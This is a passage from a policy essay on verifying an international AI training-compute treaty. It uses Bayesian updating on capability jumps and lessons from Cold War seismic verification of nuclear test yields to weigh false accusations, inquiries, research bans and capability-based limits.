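The observer next finds that the new model recalls no more obscure facts than the old one. A larger model would usually recall more, so this counts against a covert pre-training run. If unchanged recall is a fifth as likely after such a run as without one, the likelihood ratio is 0.2. The odds fall to 0.4 to 19, a probability of about 2%.

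This doesn't clear the rival of every kind of covert run, because reinforcement learning hardly affects recall. Suppose the original 5% consisted of 3% for covert pre-training and 2% for covert reinforcement learning, and that the jump doubles the odds of each:

| Relative weight | No covert run | Covert pre-training | Covert reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the jump | 95 | 3 | 2 |
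| After the jump | 95 | 6 | 4 |
| After finding unchanged recall | 95 | 1.2 | 4 |

The combined probability of the two covert explanations is about 5%, as it was at the start, but reinforcement learning is now the more likely of the two.

Observers also disagree about the starting probability. Someone who begins at 30% reaches 46% after the same jump. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for the US Congress, compares the problem to finding marks on a frozen river that nobody may cross. If the ice is thin, the water is deep and there is nothing of value on the far bank, a person probably didn't make the marks. They are more suspicious if the ice is thick and there is something worth having on the other side. The starting probability should likewise depend on what the rival would gain from a covert run and how likely it was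 to be caught.

To raise the probability of a covert training run from 10% to 90%, an observer would need evidence 81 times as likely if the run had happened as if it hadn't. Authentic records of an undeclared cluster might be that strong, but another benchmark score would not.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose an intelligence agency tests the rival's model and reports a jump. A newspaper describes the agency's report, and an allied government issues a warning based on the newspaper. An analyst who counts these as three separate pieces of evidence doubles the odds of cheating three times and gets a probability of 30%. The correct figure is still 10%, because the newspaper and the ally would have repeated the agency's finding whether or not the rival had cheated. The analyst should change the odds after each new report only to the extent that the earlier reports hadn't already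 made it likely. The claim that DeepSeek had 50,000 banned chips may have spread this way from a single social media post.

Overlap can be harder to spot when the evidence comes from separate tests. If ten benchmarks all show a large gain, the observer can be more confident that E rose. But if the observer converts all ten scores into training compute with the same assumed efficiency, an error in that assumption affects every estimate equally, and averaging the estimates won't reduce the error.

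### The dispute over 150 kilotons

American officials made a mistake of this kind about Soviet nuclear tests. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground tests to 150 kilotons. Both said they were observing it from 1976, although the US Senate didn't approve it until 1990. American analysts estimated the size of each Soviet explosion from its P waves, which travel through the Earth's interior. For the American test site in Nevada, Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests*, give this formula for large explosions:

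log₁₀(Y) = 1.25 × m − 4.95

Y is the yield in kilotons and m is the magnitude of the P waves. The rock deep under Nevada is hot and absorbs much of their energy. The colder rock under the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan transmits them well, so the same explosion has a higher magnitude there. Analysts therefore had to subtract a correction from m before using the formula. For a magnitude of 6.2, which the largest Soviet tests reached in the years after 1976, the choice of correction makes a large difference:

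| Correction to the magnitude | Estimated yield |
|---|---|
| None | about 630 kilotons |
| 0.20, which the US government adopted in 1977 | about 355 kilotons |
| 0.45, which Evernden and Marsh derive for Kazakhstan | about 175 kilotons |

*The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) describes an early warning of the problem in 1965, when the United States exploded an 80-kiloton device in Alaska and the Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons. In 1977 a review panel for the Air Force unanimously accepted that Soviet magnitudes needed correcting. To avoid underestimating Soviet tests, it recommended only about half the correction that the data supported. This made the US government less likely to miss a breach but more likely to make a false accusation. From 1981 to 1990 the government repeatedly charged the Soviet Union with "likely" violations.

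Some critics thought even the 1977 correction was too generous. *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty*, published by the conservative Heritage Foundation, objected that the Carter administration had introduced assumptions that made tests of about 300 kilotons count as compliant. But separate evidence supported the larger correction. Evernden and Marsh compared the P waves with Rayleigh waves, which travel along the surface and lose little energy to the hot rock. The uncorrected P-wave estimates were three to four times as high as those from Rayleigh waves. P-wave travel times also implied a correction of about 0.45.

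Even with that correction, five Soviet tests had estimated yields between 155 and 195 kilotons. Evernden and Marsh thought that small errors in the formula or differences in the rock could explain this without cheating. The Office of Technology Assessment found that about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests had central estimates above 150 kilotons, and that the same method put about as many American tests above that level. Some estimates above the limit are inevitable when a country tests right up to it. If a country carries out 20 tests of exactly 150 kilotons, and estimates are accurate to within a factor of 2, there is a 92% chance that at least one estimate will be 225 kilotons or more.

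Officials sometimes treated their own uncertainty as evidence of cheating. In 1988 the head of the US arms control agency told a House committee that the United States could not verify Soviet compliance beyond reasonable doubt, and gave this as the reason for calling violations likely. The measurements would have been just as uncertain if the Soviet Union had been complying, so the uncertainty was not evidence either way.

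These accounts are not fully independent. Van der Vink directed the Office of Technology Assessment's study, and Evernden took part in its workshops. Van der Vink and Paine favoured a complete test ban, and they argue that officials who opposed further limits exaggerated the technical doubts.

### Measuring together

The remedy was to measure an explosion at the test site and use the result to calibrate the seismic formula. The treaty called for both sides to exchange data on past tests after ratification, but it remained unratified, and they exchanged no data until June 1988. That year each country also let the other's scientists measure one of its explosions on site. The American method, CORRTEX, used a cable in a hole about ten metres from the device. As the shock wave crushed the cable, instruments recorded how fast the wave spread, which depends on the yield.

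Van der Vink and Paine report that CORRTEX gave readings of about 155 to 163 kilotons at the Nevada test, apparently over the limit. American officials said the explosion was clearly within the limit, and Soviet seismologists agreed, estimating it at 140 kilotons. CORRTEX was accurate only to within about 30%, so its readings were compatible with a legal test.

The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation says the success of the joint experiments led to the treaty's ratification in December 1990. Van der Vink and Paine add that the US government refused to release the yield data the Soviet Union had supplied. Outside seismologists got some of the missing yields from a Soviet journal, which in 1989 published figures for past tests. For four of those tests, yields estimated from signals recorded in Norway were within 30% of the published figures.

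The parties to a compute treaty could copy this approach. A rival might train a model under joint observation. Inspectors would then know C, could measure E by testing the model, and could calculate A. But a laboratory may change its training methods within months, whereas the rock under Kazakhstan stays the same for decades. A joint run at 10^22 FLOP might also understate the efficiency of a method whose advantage grows with scale.

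A cheat can exploit uncertainty about efficiency more easily than random error in seismic readings. The Office of Technology Assessment points out that a country that exceeds a test limit can't know whether random error will make its explosion look smaller or larger. But a developer knows roughly how efficient its own methods are. If its efficiency has only doubled while outsiders assume a tenfold improvement, it can train with five times as much compute as they will infer.

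### False alarms and missed breaches

Suppose acting against an innocent state would do harm F, while failing to act against a guilty one would do harm M. If p is the probability of a breach, and acting would prevent the harm from it, a government should act when:

p > F / (F + M)

If the probability of cheating is 10%, acting is worthwhile when the harm from missing a real violation is more than nine times the harm from acting against an innocent state. Whether that condition is met depends heavily on the response. An inquiry does little harm to an innocent state, so a 10% suspicion can easily justify one. Economic sanctions do more harm, and an attack on a data centre could start a war.

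MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would let states escalate from diplomacy and sanctions to disrupting a rival's AI development. MIRI fears that a missed breach could end in human extinction, which makes M, the harm from missing a breach, so large that almost any suspicion would seem to justify force. But a run somewhat over 10^24 FLOP need not carry that risk, since DeepSeek-V3 was trained with about three times that much. States also have less reason to comply if they expect to be punished anyway. And if a false accusation brings down the treaty, every state is free to train models without limit, so F, the harm from a false accusation, includes some of the danger the treaty was meant to prevent.

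There are also good reasons to fear missing a breach. In the 1970s the Nixon and Ford administrations could tolerate inaccurate seismic estimates because they reasoned that they would detect sustained Soviet testing above the limit, and that a single oversized test would bring little military advantage. But a single covert training run might bring a large advantage, because whoever ran it can copy the finished model and use it indefinitely.

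Under the test ban, analysts could have allowed some margin for error before alleging a violation. The Office of Technology Assessment compared this to police not fining drivers who go slightly over the speed limit, and suggested that a reading of about 180 to 190 kilotons would indicate a likely violation. A similar margin for capability would have to be much larger. In the example of the 20-fold gain, E would have to grow more than 125-fold in a year before every value in Ho's 80% interval implied a breach. Governments would miss most covert runs if they waited for that, but would punish many compliant developers if they acted on every 20-fold gain.

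### Freezing methods, lowering limits and testing capability

The MIRI draft would make capability gains easier to interpret by restricting research that makes training more efficient. A compliant developer would then have far fewer ways to make a sudden jump. Inspectors would also treat an unapproved method in a medium-sized training run as evidence of forbidden research. The draft would enforce the restrictions through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence, because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. It would exempt narrow uses such as self-driving cars.

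The main difficulty with the research ban is verification. A researcher can develop an idea on paper and test it in runs too small to need reporting, so inspectors who found every large cluster could still miss the discovery. The ban also would not prevent every innocent gain, because the draft lets people keep using existing models, and they could give those models more computation per answer. A sudden gain would therefore still not prove a covert training run, and the other parties might punish a state for secret training when it had only done forbidden research.

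Parties could instead let research continue and lower the compute limit as methods improve. For nuclear tests, the Office of Technology Assessment proposed starting with a limit that seismologists could already monitor well and lowering it as monitoring improved. For AI, the parties would lower the limit to offset gains in efficiency, whether or not monitoring had improved. Cutting the limit threefold each year would reduce it from 10^24 FLOP to 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP after three years. Sixteen H100s, the largest cluster the draft allows outside monitored facilities, could reach that in about eleven weeks at 35% utilisation. The parties would then have to search for much smaller clusters. They would also have to agree on how fast to lower the limit, and published estimates of software progress differ too much to settle it.

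A limit on capability itself would avoid the need to estimate A. Inspectors would test each new model for dangerous abilities, such as hacking, and apply the same rule however the developer had trained it. But a developer could submit a weakened model and keep a stronger one, and a better scaffold could later bring out abilities that the tests missed.

Hiring people to run the tests would be difficult too. In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari say that nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. They expect inspection procedures would need continuous revision, because AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months.

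### Advance notice and an agreed inquiry

The treaty could require developers to notify its technical body of any large efficiency gain before using it in a full-sized run. The body would then expect the jump, and could ask for a demonstration at several smaller scales. But a cheat could send a false notice as cover for a covert run. If 90% of compliant developers and 50% of cheats give notice, a notice has a likelihood ratio of 0.5 / 0.9, or about 0.56, and lowers a 10% probability of cheating to about 6%. A missing notice has a ratio of 0.5 / 0.1, or 5, and raises the probability from 10% to about 36%. A compliant developer may also fail to give notice because it didn't know how large the gain would be at full scale.

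The parties could agree to hold an inquiry before any punishment. The test ban had a modest version of this. Both sides accepted that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations, but either could ask for consultations about them. For AI, Daley recommends that the parties set up a rapid challenge process and agree beforehand what counts as a serious breach and what consequences follow, such as closer inspection or the loss of market access. An inquiry could begin by running the old and new models under the same conditions, which might explain the gain before inspectors asked for any secrets.

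States may be unwilling to request an inquiry. Andersson Sundén and colleagues find that governments have tended not to call for challenge inspections when a great power protects the suspect, and propose that unusual patterns of computing trigger an inquiry automatically. A trigger based on capability alone would start far too many inquiries. In the example with 100 developers, it would start more than 30 in a year to catch three cheats. Requiring a second sign, such as a missing notice or unexplained chip use, would reduce the false alarms but miss some cheats.

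The main danger of an inquiry is delay. Daley warns that a regime provides information but no warning if it detects a run only after the developer has trained and copied the model. An inquiry that starts with a public jump in capability will nearly always be too late to give warning, because the developer has already finished the model. The parties could set short deadlines and require the suspect to suspend further large training runs until the inquiry ends. But a suspension would delay the work of innocent developers, and a state with an undeclared cluster could keep training there.
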